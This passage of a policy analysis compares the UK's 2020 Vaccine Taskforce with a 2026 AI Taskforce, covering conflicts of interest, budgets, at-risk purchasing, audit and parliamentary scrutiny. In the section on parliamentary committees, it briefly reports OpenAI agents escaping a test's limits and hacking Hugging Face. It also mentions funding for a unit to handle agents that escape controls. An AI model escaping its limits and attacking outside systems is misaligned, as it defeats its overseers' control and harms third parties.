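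The most costly condition barred all funds at her firm, SV Health Investors, from investing in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she chaired the taskforce. SV also stopped one of them, a publicly traded investment trust, from buying or selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left. This put the trust at a disadvantage because those shares rose steeply and made up a large part of its benchmark index. SV had also just raised a new fund, whose investors could have suspended it if she stayed away too long, so she would serve for only six months. She also told the Inquiry that she had asked to approve all communications because she feared leaks.

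The rules for everyone else developed more slowly. Jones writes that the taskforce began with BEIS's general 2018 conflicts policy, tightened its procedures in November 2020 after a review, and adopted its own policy in March 2021. The UK had signed its seven original vaccine deals by 16 November 2020, so the taskforce made its main purchases largely under the general rules.

Officials did enforce those rules, sometimes to the annoyance of the experts. Dix was on paid secondment from C4X Discovery, a drug company he chaired. When C4X made a deal with Sanofi, one of the vaccine makers, Osgood told him to leave a discussion of the Sanofi vaccine, which he had assessed. Dix had declared the deal, had no personal part in it and says it had nothing to do with vaccines. He took his exclusion as one more sign that civil servants suspected their industry colleagues of working for commercial gain.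 Osgood was right to exclude him, though his irritation is understandable, because Sanofi was doing business with the company that employed him. The taskforce lost little by his absence, since it already had his report.

Bates's role was harder to separate from his interests. He ran the trade association for British biotechnology companies, and under the taskforce's July 2020 structure he jointly led its work on industrial legacy, which dealt with lasting investment in vaccine manufacturing. The 2020 checks were good at excluding people with money in a particular vaccine, but they could not remove the industry's general interest in public investment.

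Critics also objected to Bingham's appointment because the government had not advertised the job and she had personal links to Johnson. They were at university together, and her mother's first cousin is married to Johnson's sister Rachel, who was in Bingham's year at school. Bingham's husband, Jesse Norman, was a Conservative MP and a Treasury minister while the taskforce was asking the Treasury for money. The government was also awarding emergency contracts for protective equipment at the time, which made any informal appointment look worse.

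Bingham accepts that there was no formal open selection, but says the post was temporary, advisory and unpaid. She says she understands that officials had considered a broad list of names. She also says that she would not call her relationship with Johnson "very close" and that she has never been political. Jones also understands that Johnson chose Bingham for her experience in biotechnology.

Bingham's record shows that she was qualified, but not that the method of choosing her was sound. Much of the taskforce was recruited through existing relationships. Vallance had sat on the scientific advisory board of a dementia fund that SV manages, Bingham had backed Dix as chief executive of two companies, and Todd had worked with Elliott at the Ministry of Defence. Hiring this way was fast, which was a good reason to do it in an epidemic. But a Prime Minister with worse judgement or less capable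 contacts could use the same method to appoint someone incompetent. The AI Taskforce has had months to recruit, so it has much less excuse for skipping an open competition.

### Who works for the AI Taskforce

The AI Taskforce's leaders come mainly from government. Vallance also worked for GlaxoSmithKline from 2006 and became its president of research and development in 2012, six years before he entered government, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Lord Patrick Vallance*. The vaccine effort needed that background. Jones says Vallance founded the Vaccine Taskforce as a scientist with relevant experience, not as part of his job as chief scientific adviser, and warns that a future adviser might lack such experience. The same concern now applies to Vallance, because he is chairing a taskforce outside his old field.

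Ilott is closer to the subject, as a founding director of AISI. DSIT made him its interim director general for AI in August 2025. It says that before he worked on Covid-19, he was a researcher at the Institute for Government and worked on Brexit in the civil service. He has spent several years working with AI specialists, but his published biography lists no job at a technology company.

The taskforce has also gained one technical specialist, Jade Leung, as its security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She was the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI until the end of September, so she was presumably the unnamed adviser in the government's July fact sheet. No.10 was still looking for an AI adviser on 22 October, according to a Guardian report summarised in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing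 Street* (2026).

By early December 2026 the government appeared not to have named any industry recruits, secondees or advisory board for the AI Taskforce, though it may have hired people without announcing them. An earlier AI taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 and later turned into AISI, published the names of its board members. According to Computer Weekly, they included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing prize in computing, and Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI. The government also has a responsible AI panel with an independent chair and 14 external members, which first met in March 2026, but it advises GDS, not the AI Taskforce.

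On this evidence, the AI Taskforce looks more like the Vaccine Taskforce of April 2020, which had Vallance and a team of officials, than the unit Bingham built. It starts with more knowledge than the BEIS team had, because AISI's technical staff work in the same part of government. But they specialise in testing advanced models, and the taskforce also needs people who have changed how a large organisation works.

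### Company money and Matt Clifford's two jobs

AI companies already help the government in ways that vaccine makers mostly did not in 2020. *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships* (Horton, 2026) reported that Meta had given $1 million for AI fellows to spend a year inside government building tools for transport, public safety and national security, such as software that helps councils prioritise repairs. The government also agreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to develop an AI assistant for job seekers and test it later in 2026.

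The fellowships are less worrying than they may sound. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, runs the scheme, and the four fellows Horton names came from universities and the institute, not Meta. They are to publish their tools as open source, so anyone can inspect and reuse the code. Still, Meta is a possible supplier, and it is paying for expertise that the government could easily afford. If Pfizer had paid for Dix's team, few people would have trusted the team's choice of vaccines. The fellows are building tools, not choosing suppliers, but the arrangement would be much harder to defend if they started to advise on purchases.

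The government's handling of Matt Clifford showed how badly a dual role could go. Clifford wrote the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, had advised the Prime Minister on AI and sat on the 2023 AI taskforce's board. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to run its relations with governments outside North America. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he planned to keep the ARIA post.

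Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions.

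Officials had known since 31 July. The science minister said in his reply that officials had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). Clifford decided on 6 September to resign. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

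McDonald let him stay until 6 November under stricter rules. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts, but he did not directly answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. He should have said that it is not enough when someone chairs a public research funder and lobbies governments for a company in one of the funder's main fields.

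Clifford held no announced post at the AI Taskforce. Taking a job in industry after advising government is neither rare nor improper in itself, but it can give a company detailed knowledge of how ministers think. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complains that British startups must now compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. Safeguards during a public appointment do little to prevent this advantage, because advisers keep their contacts and knowledge when they leave.

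### Why AI conflicts are harder to contain

Bingham's case was easier because she invested in treatments, not preventive vaccines, so she understood drug development without owning the products she was judging. The government could limit a ban to one kind of company for a limited period. The important decisions involved a handful of contracts, and an expert with a conflict over one vaccine could still work on the others.

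AI has no such clear boundary. A company that sells a general-purpose model to a hospital may sell the same model to a benefits office or the armed forces. Government decisions on data centres, copyright or safety rules can also change the company's value, even when it is not bidding for anything. Under McDonald's safeguards, Clifford was to stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, directly or indirectly. The chair of a general science funder could perhaps do that for two months, but an Anthropic or OpenAI employee at the AI Taskforce would have to miss much of the work.

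Share ownership makes this worse, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and people who leave may keep them for years. The government could ask recruits to sell, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, and someone with a large holding may turn the job down. Bingham's firm also knew roughly how long its restrictions would last, whereas the AI Taskforce has no announced end date. Few investors would accept an open-ended ban on investing in AI, which now affects companies in most industries.

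Avoiding the industry altogether would be a mistake too. Officials who do not understand the technology depend on salespeople to explain it, which gives suppliers influence without anyone having to declare an interest. It would be better to look for people from a neighbouring field, as Bingham was. For public services, that could mean people who have introduced AI in a bank or a hospital and have no stake in the companies that make the models. The government has already tried something similar with CustomerFirst, a unit for improving public services that Horton describes. Tristan Thomas, a former executive at the online bank Monzo, leads it, and Greg Jackson, the head of Octopus Energy, co-chairs it. Such people have interests of their own, since government policy matters a great deal to an energy company, but officials can keep Jackson away from energy decisions far more easily than they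 could keep an AI company's employee away from decisions about AI.

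## Money, approval and spending under uncertainty

The Vaccine Taskforce's experts could identify the most promising vaccines, but nobody could know which would work, so the government paid for several in advance. It sped up its usual spending checks but kept them. The AI Taskforce has no published budget or approval route of its own. Some of the spending it may want resembles the vaccine purchases, but much of it would commit the government to one choice for years.

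### How a vaccine purchase went through Whitehall

In April 2020, BEIS officials counted about 190 Covid-19 vaccines in development around the world. They dropped any that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. They cut the list to 23 based on each vaccine's likely immune response and whether its maker could deliver what it promised. The taskforce then began detailed checks on 12 of them, and BEIS opened negotiations with six companies while it kept talking to others.

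The checks produced written judgements without a common scoring system, which made it harder to compare how officials had chosen each vaccine. Officials told the National Audit Office that ministers were deciding as information arrived and could not compare different types of vaccine in real time. That is fair when other countries are competing for the same doses, but a simple score sheet would have made the choices easier to defend later.

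Once the experts had picked a vaccine, the taskforce outlined a deal with the company, and McTernan negotiated the legal terms. Other members worked out what help the company needed with factories and trials. Small companies usually wanted more of this help, and more cash in advance, than large ones. Meanwhile, Elliott oversaw the writing of the business case, which often ran to more than 100 pages. The standard template covered strategy, economics, commercial terms and management but had no section on science. Bingham thought this was a serious gap in a document about an unproven vaccine.

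Elliott took the finished papers to the permanent secretary of BEIS, who had to approve them as accounting officer, and then to the ministerial panel. Its four members were:

- the Business Secretary, Alok Sharma
- the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock
- the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, Steve Barclay, who was the minister in charge of public spending
- the Cabinet Office minister for efficiency, Lord Agnew

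The panel met at short notice, and Bingham, Elliott and McTernan attended its meetings to answer questions. By 8 December 2020 it had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

The government kept the full business case, the accounting officer's assessment and the BEIS investment committee that examined large proposals. The committee now took seven to nine days instead of four weeks, a faster timetable that BEIS had already used for Brexit projects. In September 2020 the Treasury raised the amount BEIS could spend on one investment without its approval from £70 million to £150 million, and the Cabinet Office raised its limit for commercial deals from £10 million to £50 million. For the largest deals, one panel meeting replaced separate approvals by the Treasury and other ministers.

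The UK agreed outline terms for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 20 July and signed the contract in October. A faster committee saved three weeks, but the process still took about three months. The outline agreements may have mattered more because, although they were not binding, they let the UK claim an early place in the queue while lawyers and officials finished their work.

### The £5.2 billion business case

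The taskforce also needed the Treasury's approval for the whole programme. In June 2020, BEIS asked for up to £5.2 billion to buy as many as 12 vaccines, with an option on two more, and to pay for factories, clinical trials and staff. It assumed an average of £294 million per vaccine. Bingham admits that the total involved a lot of guesswork, because the team did not yet know the prices, the number of doses or who would need them.

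BEIS's estimate of the benefits was even rougher, at between £11 billion and £231 billion before counting wider health and social benefits. Bingham thought the method was unsuitable, and such a wide range gave little idea of the likely return. The estimate was still useful for the decision, because even the lowest figure was about twice the cost.

The sources disagree about when the Treasury approved the money. The UK government wrote in its 2023 review that the taskforce agreed the business case with the Treasury in July 2020, but Bingham and the National Audit Office both give September. September is more likely, because the auditors were examining the programme as it happened and the review came out three years later. Officials may have settled the figures in July, before formal approval.

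Bingham complained that the Treasury was too slow, although she says the delay did not hold up her team, which had authority to negotiate and needed formal consent only for binding commitments. By the end of August, the UK had outline deals for five vaccines and a signed contract with AstraZeneca, so ministers must have been able to approve that purchase before the overall budget was final.

The Treasury allowed BEIS to spend the money only on activities up to 2022-23, and turned down a further £300 million for manufacturing antibody treatments. But it let BEIS move funds between purposes as plans changed, which was important because the first estimates were soon out of date. Vaccines cost more than BEIS had expected, and although BEIS cut the planned number from 12 to a maximum of nine in November, the budget still rose to £6.1 billion.

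### Paying before anyone knew the result

At-risk spending means paying for a product before anyone knows whether it will work. The UK agreed to pay £914 million upfront in the five vaccine contracts it had signed by 8 December 2020. The companies used the money to start manufacturing and run trials, and it counted towards the price of the doses if the regulator approved the vaccine. If the vaccine failed, the UK would get a full refund under one contract, part of its money back under two, and nothing back under the other two.

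On 3 April 2020, Bingham asked the vaccine experts on Vallance's advisory board how likely any Covid-19 vaccine was to succeed. They estimated about a 15% chance for each vaccine already in clinical trials and 10% or less for each of the others. The taskforce's business case used a range of 5% to 10%.

Buying several vaccines improves the odds. If each has a 15% chance, each has an 85% chance of failing. If the chances are independent, meaning that the result for one vaccine tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all six fail is 0.85 multiplied by itself six times, or about 38%. The chance that at least one works is therefore 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. The same sum for other numbers of vaccines gives:

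| Vaccines bought | 5% chance each | 10% chance each | 15% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 26% | 47% | 62% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 86% |
| 14 | 51% | 77% | 90% |

In June 2020, BEIS estimated the chance of getting a successful vaccine to the public on schedule at between 26% and 77%. The table gives the same figures for six vaccines with a 5% chance of success each and for fourteen with a 10% chance each. Fourteen was the most BEIS planned to buy, and 10% was the most hopeful of the odds. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that officials did much the same calculation.

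This calculation is weak because it assumes that the vaccines would succeed or fail independently. Nobody had developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus, and if vaccines could not stop this virus, all of them would have failed together. Suppose there was a 50% chance of that, and otherwise each vaccine had a 30% chance of success. Each would still have a 15% chance overall, but six would give only a 44% chance of at least one success, twelve would give 49%, and buying more could never raise the chance above 50%.

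The taskforce reduced the risk by spreading its purchases across four types of vaccine, two well established and two much newer. This protected the UK if one type failed, but not if none of them worked against the virus.

The regulator eventually approved all seven vaccines in the original portfolio, the last in December 2022. If each had had an independent 15% chance, the chance of all seven being approved was about one in 585,000. The experts were therefore too pessimistic, or the vaccines' chances were closely linked, or both. Given what it knew at the time, the taskforce was right to buy several vaccines, but its success is not good evidence that governments can identify which projects will succeed when each is unlikely to.

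The main reason to accept the risk was the cost of waiting. In its end-of-year report, the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) put the cost of the pandemic at £20.8 billion a month in lost output. Suppose the taskforce paid £180 million upfront, roughly the average in the first five contracts, for a vaccine with a 15% chance of success. If none of the money is refundable, the expected loss is 85% of it, or £153 million. If a successful vaccine would end restrictions a month sooner and save a tenth of the monthly cost, the expected gain is 15% of £2.08 billion, or £312 million. The gain shrinks with each extra vaccine, because another one may already have worked, but the first few purchases were easy to justify.

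### The purchases that came to nothing

The UK made little or no use of four of its seven original vaccines. Those four accounted for 210 million of the 357 million doses it had arranged by December 2020. Two other arrangements also produced much less than the government had hoped.

| Purchase | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Valneva | 60 million doses | The UK ended the contract in September 2021 |
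| Janssen | 30 million | The UK cut the order to 20 million and donated them all |
| Sanofi-GSK | 60 million | The UK cut the order to 7.5 million |
| Novavax | 60 million | The UK cut the order to between 1 and 16 million |
| CureVac | 50 million | The company withdrew the vaccine before a final contract |
| COVAX, an international buying pool | Up to 27 million | The UK took about 15 million and donated nearly all of them |

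The cost of the cancelled and reduced orders is hard to determine because the UK government listed them in its review but did not give the money lost on each contract. The National Audit Office had left out individual prices in 2020 because BEIS argued that publishing them would hurt its negotiations. The UK paid a £65 million deposit to COVAX and nothing in advance to CureVac. Valneva and Novavax shared the £914 million in upfront payments with the makers of the three vaccines that the UK used most.

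Most of these vaccines arrived after others had already met the need, rather than failing scientifically, so the money spent on them was more like an insurance premium than a bad investment.

The taskforce's investments in new buildings were less successful. In May 2020, BEIS announced £93 million to open a vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire in summer 2021, a year early. By August it expected the centre to be only two or three months early. The government put in another £48 million in 2021, and the centre's board decided to sell it in April 2022. The taskforce also spent £127 million on a plant in Braintree, which the UK did not need for Covid-19 vaccines and is now used for cell and gene therapies. Adding equipment and reserving space at existing factories worked much better. Oxford Biomedica, for example, made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses.

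### The AI Taskforce's money

The Cabinet Office announced no budget for the AI Taskforce at its launch, and by early December 2026 the government appeared not to have published a budget, spending limit or special approval route for it. Unless ministers have agreed other arrangements privately, the taskforce has to follow the ordinary spending rules or ask other departments to pay.

The government has found a good deal of money for AI elsewhere. *Budget 2026*, a City AM article (Koopman, 2026), put the new funding announced by the Chancellor, John Healey, in October at more than £700 million. Most of it is for security, including £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their intended controls. The largest items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) were £165 million for protection against biological threats and £120 million for AISI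 to spend on testing and research, not on introducing AI into public services.

Older funds are closer to the taskforce's remit. The 2025 spending review, which set departmental budgets for several years, allocated £2 billion to AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30 and planned a fund to help public bodies adopt it, according to Highways Magazine. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £1.9 billion for digital projects across government, including AI tools and replacements for old computer systems. That money went to DSIT, and some of it probably followed GDS to the culture department. If so, the AI Taskforce would have to negotiate for funds intended for work it now leads.

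This may change soon. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to an upcoming spending review, which would be the obvious time to give the taskforce a multi-year budget. Until then, the taskforce can advise departments on what to buy, but it may have little to offer a hospital or council that cannot afford to follow the advice.

### The case for ring-fenced money and fast approval

A ring-fenced budget is money that officials can spend only on a stated purpose. Sir Richard Sykes, who reviewed the Vaccine Taskforce's work in 2020, wrote in its end-of-year report that it was "inconceivable" that the unit could have secured its vaccines without such a budget and a dedicated approval process. Bingham had asked him to do the review, so he was not entirely independent, and much of the early deal-making came before the Treasury approved the budget. But companies had good reason to take the UK's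 offers seriously once they knew it could pay.

Coleman and Lawrence want the same for the AI Taskforce, along with a "licence to spend under uncertainty", partly to attract talented staff. They accept that some bets would fail. A good practical argument for their proposal is that a department may have to pay for an AI system whose savings go to someone else. If a hospital buys software that gets patients home sooner, for example, the local council may have to provide more care. A central fund could pay for trials that no single department would choose to fund, and it would stop managers from spending the money on this winter's problems instead.

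The argument for a large fund is weaker. A unit with a big budget and a deadline will find things to buy, whether or not the people who must use them want them. Departments could also accept free pilots and then drop them when they had to pay the running costs. A modest fund for trials would avoid most of these problems if departments agreed in advance to pay for anything that met a set standard.

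Faster approval would probably achieve less than it did in 2020. Saving three weeks was worth a lot when the pandemic was costing £20.8 billion a month, but much less when a hospital needs a year or two to connect a new system to its records and train its staff. Faster approval would help more with small experiments, where a month's wait could take as long as the work.

The AI Taskforce could also improve on the Vaccine Taskforce's business cases. Bingham wanted them to examine the science. Similarly, an AI business case should include evidence that the system works on the buyer's own data and an estimate of the cost of replacing it.

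### Which AI decisions are like buying vaccines

The portfolio approach worked in 2020 because clinical trials gave fairly clear results within months, the UK could drop a vaccine that failed or came too late, and one success was enough to protect most of the population. AI purchases rarely meet all these conditions, but some come close.

The closest parallel is a £100 million procurement scheme run by Sovereign AI, the government's programme for backing British AI companies. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced the first four competitions in August, on hospital productivity, efficient computing, defence systems and the security of AI agents. Companies can get some payments upfront and keep the intellectual property they create. The government can try several products and stop paying for those that fail, and the sums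 are small enough that a failure does little harm.

Backing more companies improves the odds more slowly for AI than it did for vaccines, because the companies may be working on different problems. A tool that schedules hospital appointments does nothing for national defence. If the government backed twelve companies with a 15% chance each, all working on the same problem, it would have an 86% chance of at least one success. If it split them evenly among four problems, the chance for each problem would be only 39%. Many of the companies may also build on the same few frontier models, so a price rise or a loss of access could affect them all at once.

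It is also harder to tell whether an AI product has worked than whether a vaccine has. The medicines regulator made a yes-or-no decision on each vaccine, and an approved vaccine worked much the same in Leeds as in Cardiff. A scheduling tool may save time in one hospital but waste it in another with older computers. The government would need to define success before each trial and test the product in several ordinary places as well as in the hospital most eager to use it.

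The vaccine factories are a better guide to the risks of large computing projects than the vaccine contracts are, because the government cannot build several national supercomputers and keep the best one. *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026) reported a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a supercomputer due in 2030. The government has to choose a site, a power supply and a design years before it knows which chips and models people will want, and it will have spent most of the money by the time it finds out whether it chose well. The investment may still be worthwhile, but only if the country needs the computing power.

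Long contracts for cloud computing (renting computers and software over the internet) also tie the buyer in, though less visibly. Once a department has moved its records to one supplier, trained its staff and built other systems around the service, leaving can cost more than the original contract. Switching vaccines was much easier. The UK gave many people AstraZeneca for their first two doses and then mostly used Pfizer or Moderna for boosters, because the evidence favoured them and the taskforce had kept both in its portfolio.

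Coleman and Lawrence suggest ensuring that critical public systems can move between model providers and, if necessary, to alternatives run in Britain. This would cost more at first, because engineers would have to design and test each system with more than one model, but the expense would probably be worthwhile for a benefits office or a hospital.

The AI Taskforce could also copy the Vaccine Taskforce's use of options. The UK first ordered 40 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech, and in April 2021 it used an option to buy 60 million more. A department could likewise pay for a short trial of an AI system and secure a price for a wider contract, with no obligation to sign it. Suppliers would charge for this or offer a smaller discount, but the department could leave cheaply if the trial went badly.

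## Auditing and parliamentary scrutiny of fast decisions

In 2020 the government bought vaccines quickly under auditors' scrutiny and kept most of its usual spending controls. It bought protective equipment in the same hurry but with much weaker controls, and wasted almost £10 billion. A minister answers to Parliament for the AI Taskforce, but the government has published so little about the unit's work that MPs can hardly judge it.

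### Who answered for the Vaccine Taskforce

Sharma answered to Parliament for the Vaccine Taskforce, but the National Audit Office pointed out that its chair, Bingham, was not accountable to his department, BEIS. Instead, a "senior responsible owner", the official who answers for a project's performance, reported to the BEIS accounting officer. The senior responsible owner took up the post in June 2020, but the government did not settle its exact responsibilities until November, after the UK had signed at least four vaccine contracts.

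This caused little trouble while Sharma and Bingham agreed, but it was harder to tell who was responsible when a decision involved several departments. In June 2020 the taskforce provisionally agreed to buy a million doses of AstraZeneca's long-acting antibodies, for people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. The government announced the deal in July but never signed a contract. Bingham told the Covid Inquiry that she did not know who had decided against it, though she believed cost was one of the health department's concerns. She thought ministers should have defended the decision in public. She had wanted the purchase, so she is not a neutral witness, but if the taskforce's own chair did not know who had stopped it, MPs would have struggled to find out.

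Bingham gave evidence five times to select committees, the groups of MPs or peers that examine a department or subject. She liked these hearings because she could explain the difficulties without following the press office's "lines".

Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, asked Sykes to do his first review in the summer of 2020, after criticism from parts of the government. He strongly endorsed the taskforce's strategy and staff. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which reported to the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, also praised the taskforce in November. Such reviews can help a team improve and protect it from unfair attacks, but Parliament needs a reviewer whom the taskforce did not choose.

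### The 2020 audit

Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, decided in July 2020 to investigate the taskforce while it was still choosing vaccines. His staff started in August and reported on 16 December, eight days after the vaccination campaign began. Their main findings were:

- The UK had signed five contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Two outline deals would bring the total to 357 million doses and £3.7 billion.
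- The government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion in all, including the cost of giving people the vaccines in England and helping other countries.
- Four of the five contracts gave the UK some priority in the queue for doses, but none gave it rights to the vaccine's intellectual property.
- Public Health England and the NHS, which had the most experience of running vaccination campaigns, had no regular senior seat on the taskforce's boards until September.
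- In four of the five contracts, there was no limit on what the government might have to pay if people harmed by a vaccine made successful claims against its manufacturer.

The last finding meant that the contracts could cost more than £2.9 billion. Many companies had asked for protection against all legal claims. Ministers refused, but they agreed to indemnities (promises to cover the companies' legal liabilities) for a range of specific circumstances. The companies had a reasonable case, because the government was asking them to work much faster than usual.

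Ministers also had little time to bargain. By Bingham's account, Pfizer and BioNTech called in July 2020 to say that the Trump administration planned to requisition all of their available vaccine. To protect its place in the queue, the UK had to agree binding terms on indemnity within 24 hours. Elliott and McTernan met the deadline because officials had spent the previous weeks estimating the possible liability. An independent auditor should examine an open-ended promise made in a day, even if it was the right decision.

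In a National Audit Office statement, Davies said the government had worked "quickly and effectively" to secure access to vaccines, but his report did not assess value for money. His staff invited four vaccine suppliers to describe working with the government, and only one did.

### Whether the audit came too early

Bingham objected "very strongly" to the audit when Davies proposed it, and the National Audit Office delayed the start by a month. In January 2021 she wrote to Davies that the investigation was "poorly conceived in its outline and inadequate in its execution". She argued that five months of requests had distracted the taskforce at a crucial time, and that an audit begun in November or later would have produced more insight. She also complained that his team lacked specialist skills and was unwilling to bring in outside experts. She sent copies to two committee chairs, the Business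 Secretary and the Speaker of the House of Commons.

Her complaint about timing is partly fair. In July 2020 the taskforce was still assessing vaccines and had signed no contracts, and its leaders had little time to spare. But she told the Inquiry that she had not expected to sign any before the autumn, and the UK signed with AstraZeneca in August, the month the audit began. If the auditors had waited until November, the government would already have committed most of the money.

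Davies argued that by starting early, his staff could "help sharpen your thinking" and point out serious risks while officials could still act on them. It is hard to tell whether the audit had this effect. The NHS gained its regular seat in September and officials defined the senior responsible owner's job in November, both during the audit, but the National Audit Office does not claim credit for either change.

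The early start had a clearer benefit for Parliament. On 11 January 2021, Bingham and Elliott appeared before the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons. Davies also attended, according to the committee's *Covid-19* (2021). The government later noted in its response that the committee had based the session on Davies's report. If he had followed Bingham's timetable, MPs would have had to rely much more on the government's own account while it was still buying vaccines.

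Bingham was only partly right that the auditors needed scientific expertise. An auditor can find an uncapped indemnity or a job without a clear description without understanding virology, and Davies's team deliberately did not assess whether the vaccines were safe or effective. Specialists would have helped with the team's criticism that officials had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, because judging whether such a scale would have been meaningful in the summer of 2020 takes scientific knowledge. A small audit team that included one or two vaccine experts and made fewer requests would probably have met most of her objections without delaying Parliament's scrutiny.

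### The £10 billion wasted on protective equipment

The Covid Inquiry published its findings on medical equipment purchasing on 14 July 2026, ten days before the government announced the AI Taskforce. The UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks and gowns, and wasted nearly two thirds of it, according to the Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). The waste was more than three times the expected cost of the first five vaccine contracts. Many health and care workers still went without proper protection.

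The most notorious part of the system was the High Priority Lane, often called the VIP lane, which gave faster attention to some offers of equipment, including ones that politicians and officials had referred. Hallett found that some suppliers received favourable treatment because of their connections to the government. She did not identify cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final contract decisions, and she blamed a lack of preparation, not bad intentions. But she concluded that the government should never have set up the lane and must not repeat it. Her published findings are incomplete because she has had to withhold a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, until criminal proceedings end.

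The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) describes weaknesses well beyond the lane. Set against the way the Vaccine Taskforce worked, the main differences were:

| | Vaccine Taskforce | Protective equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending checks | A full business case and an accounting officer's assessment for each large deal | No adequate processes to control spending |
| Expertise | Industry specialists examined each company's trials and factories | Too few officials with the right skills, and poor plans for using outside advisers |
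| Personal connections | BEIS kept a register of conflicts and its staff shared it weekly | The priority lane tended to favour suppliers with government connections |
| Information on need | The health department gave a planning figure of 30 million people | Buyers could not easily find out what was in stock or how fast staff were using it |

The Vaccine Taskforce also bought doses that the UK never used, but it did so deliberately, as insurance. Equipment buyers had no such plan, and some bought too much because they did not know what hospitals needed. Some of the equipment was also substandard.

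The taskforce's controls might not have saved the whole £10 billion. Hospitals needed masks within days, and officials had to sort through far more offers than the taskforce did. Requiring a 100-page business case for every order would have delayed supplies to nurses. The government could still have prepared simpler checks before the pandemic, and Hallett's recommendations include training procurement officials and replacing outdated data systems.

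Buying AI for public services may be more like buying protective equipment than buying vaccines, because hundreds of public bodies will be buying from many suppliers. If the AI Taskforce recommends products to them, it will need a fair way to handle companies that know someone in No.10, or it could unintentionally create a new priority lane.

### Who answers for the AI Taskforce

Narayan answers for the AI Taskforce in the House of Commons. Vallance sits in the House of Lords but cannot answer for the government there, because he is no longer a minister. A Commons committee can invite him to give evidence but cannot order a member of the Lords to attend. His duty to explain himself is therefore much weaker than Narayan's, although he has the more prominent role in the government's publicity. The government could fix this by promising that he will appear whenever a committee asks.

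Responsibility for the money is probably simpler. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, would normally answer for it as accounting officer, unless the government has made separate arrangements for the OPMC.

Parliament's first questions were about the abolition of DSIT. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reported that Baroness Smith, a Labour peer, defended the move by saying that AI required "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". The urgent question in the Lords about funding and strategy was sensible, and the funding part still needs an answer because the AI Taskforce has no published budget.

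House of Commons committees took up AI in September, but they asked mostly about safety. Onwurah, a committee chair, began her letter to Narayan with an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also raised Clifford's conflict of interest, but did not ask about the AI Taskforce.

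The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, has provided the most scrutiny. Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and that he looked forward to meeting the committee in October.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned AI researchers, four AI companies and three officials on 13 October, according to the witness list for its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The officials were Little, AISI director Henry de Zoete, and Alexandra Jones, who had led the first vaccine team at BEIS. Vallance, Narayan and Ilott were not on the list, so the committee heard from the taskforce's host department but not from anyone who runs the taskforce.

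Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is awkwardly placed to scrutinise the AI Taskforce. The House of Commons appointed it to examine the business department, as its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states, while the taskforce belongs to the centre of government. The report, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI, such as the lack of legal powers to inspect models or stop dangerous work, and nearly all of them concern companies. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which has traditionally examined the Cabinet Office, would be a natural choice to examine the taskforce, but by early December no committee appeared to have held a hearing devoted to it.

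A committee that tried to scrutinise the AI Taskforce would have little published evidence to examine. The government has published the taskforce's broad remit, its leaders' appointments and Narayan's October statement, but apparently no work plan or progress report. The taskforce is only four months old, and the Vaccine Taskforce had not published a report on its results at that age either, but the National Audit Office was already investigating the Vaccine Taskforce by then.

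### Whether AI is an emergency

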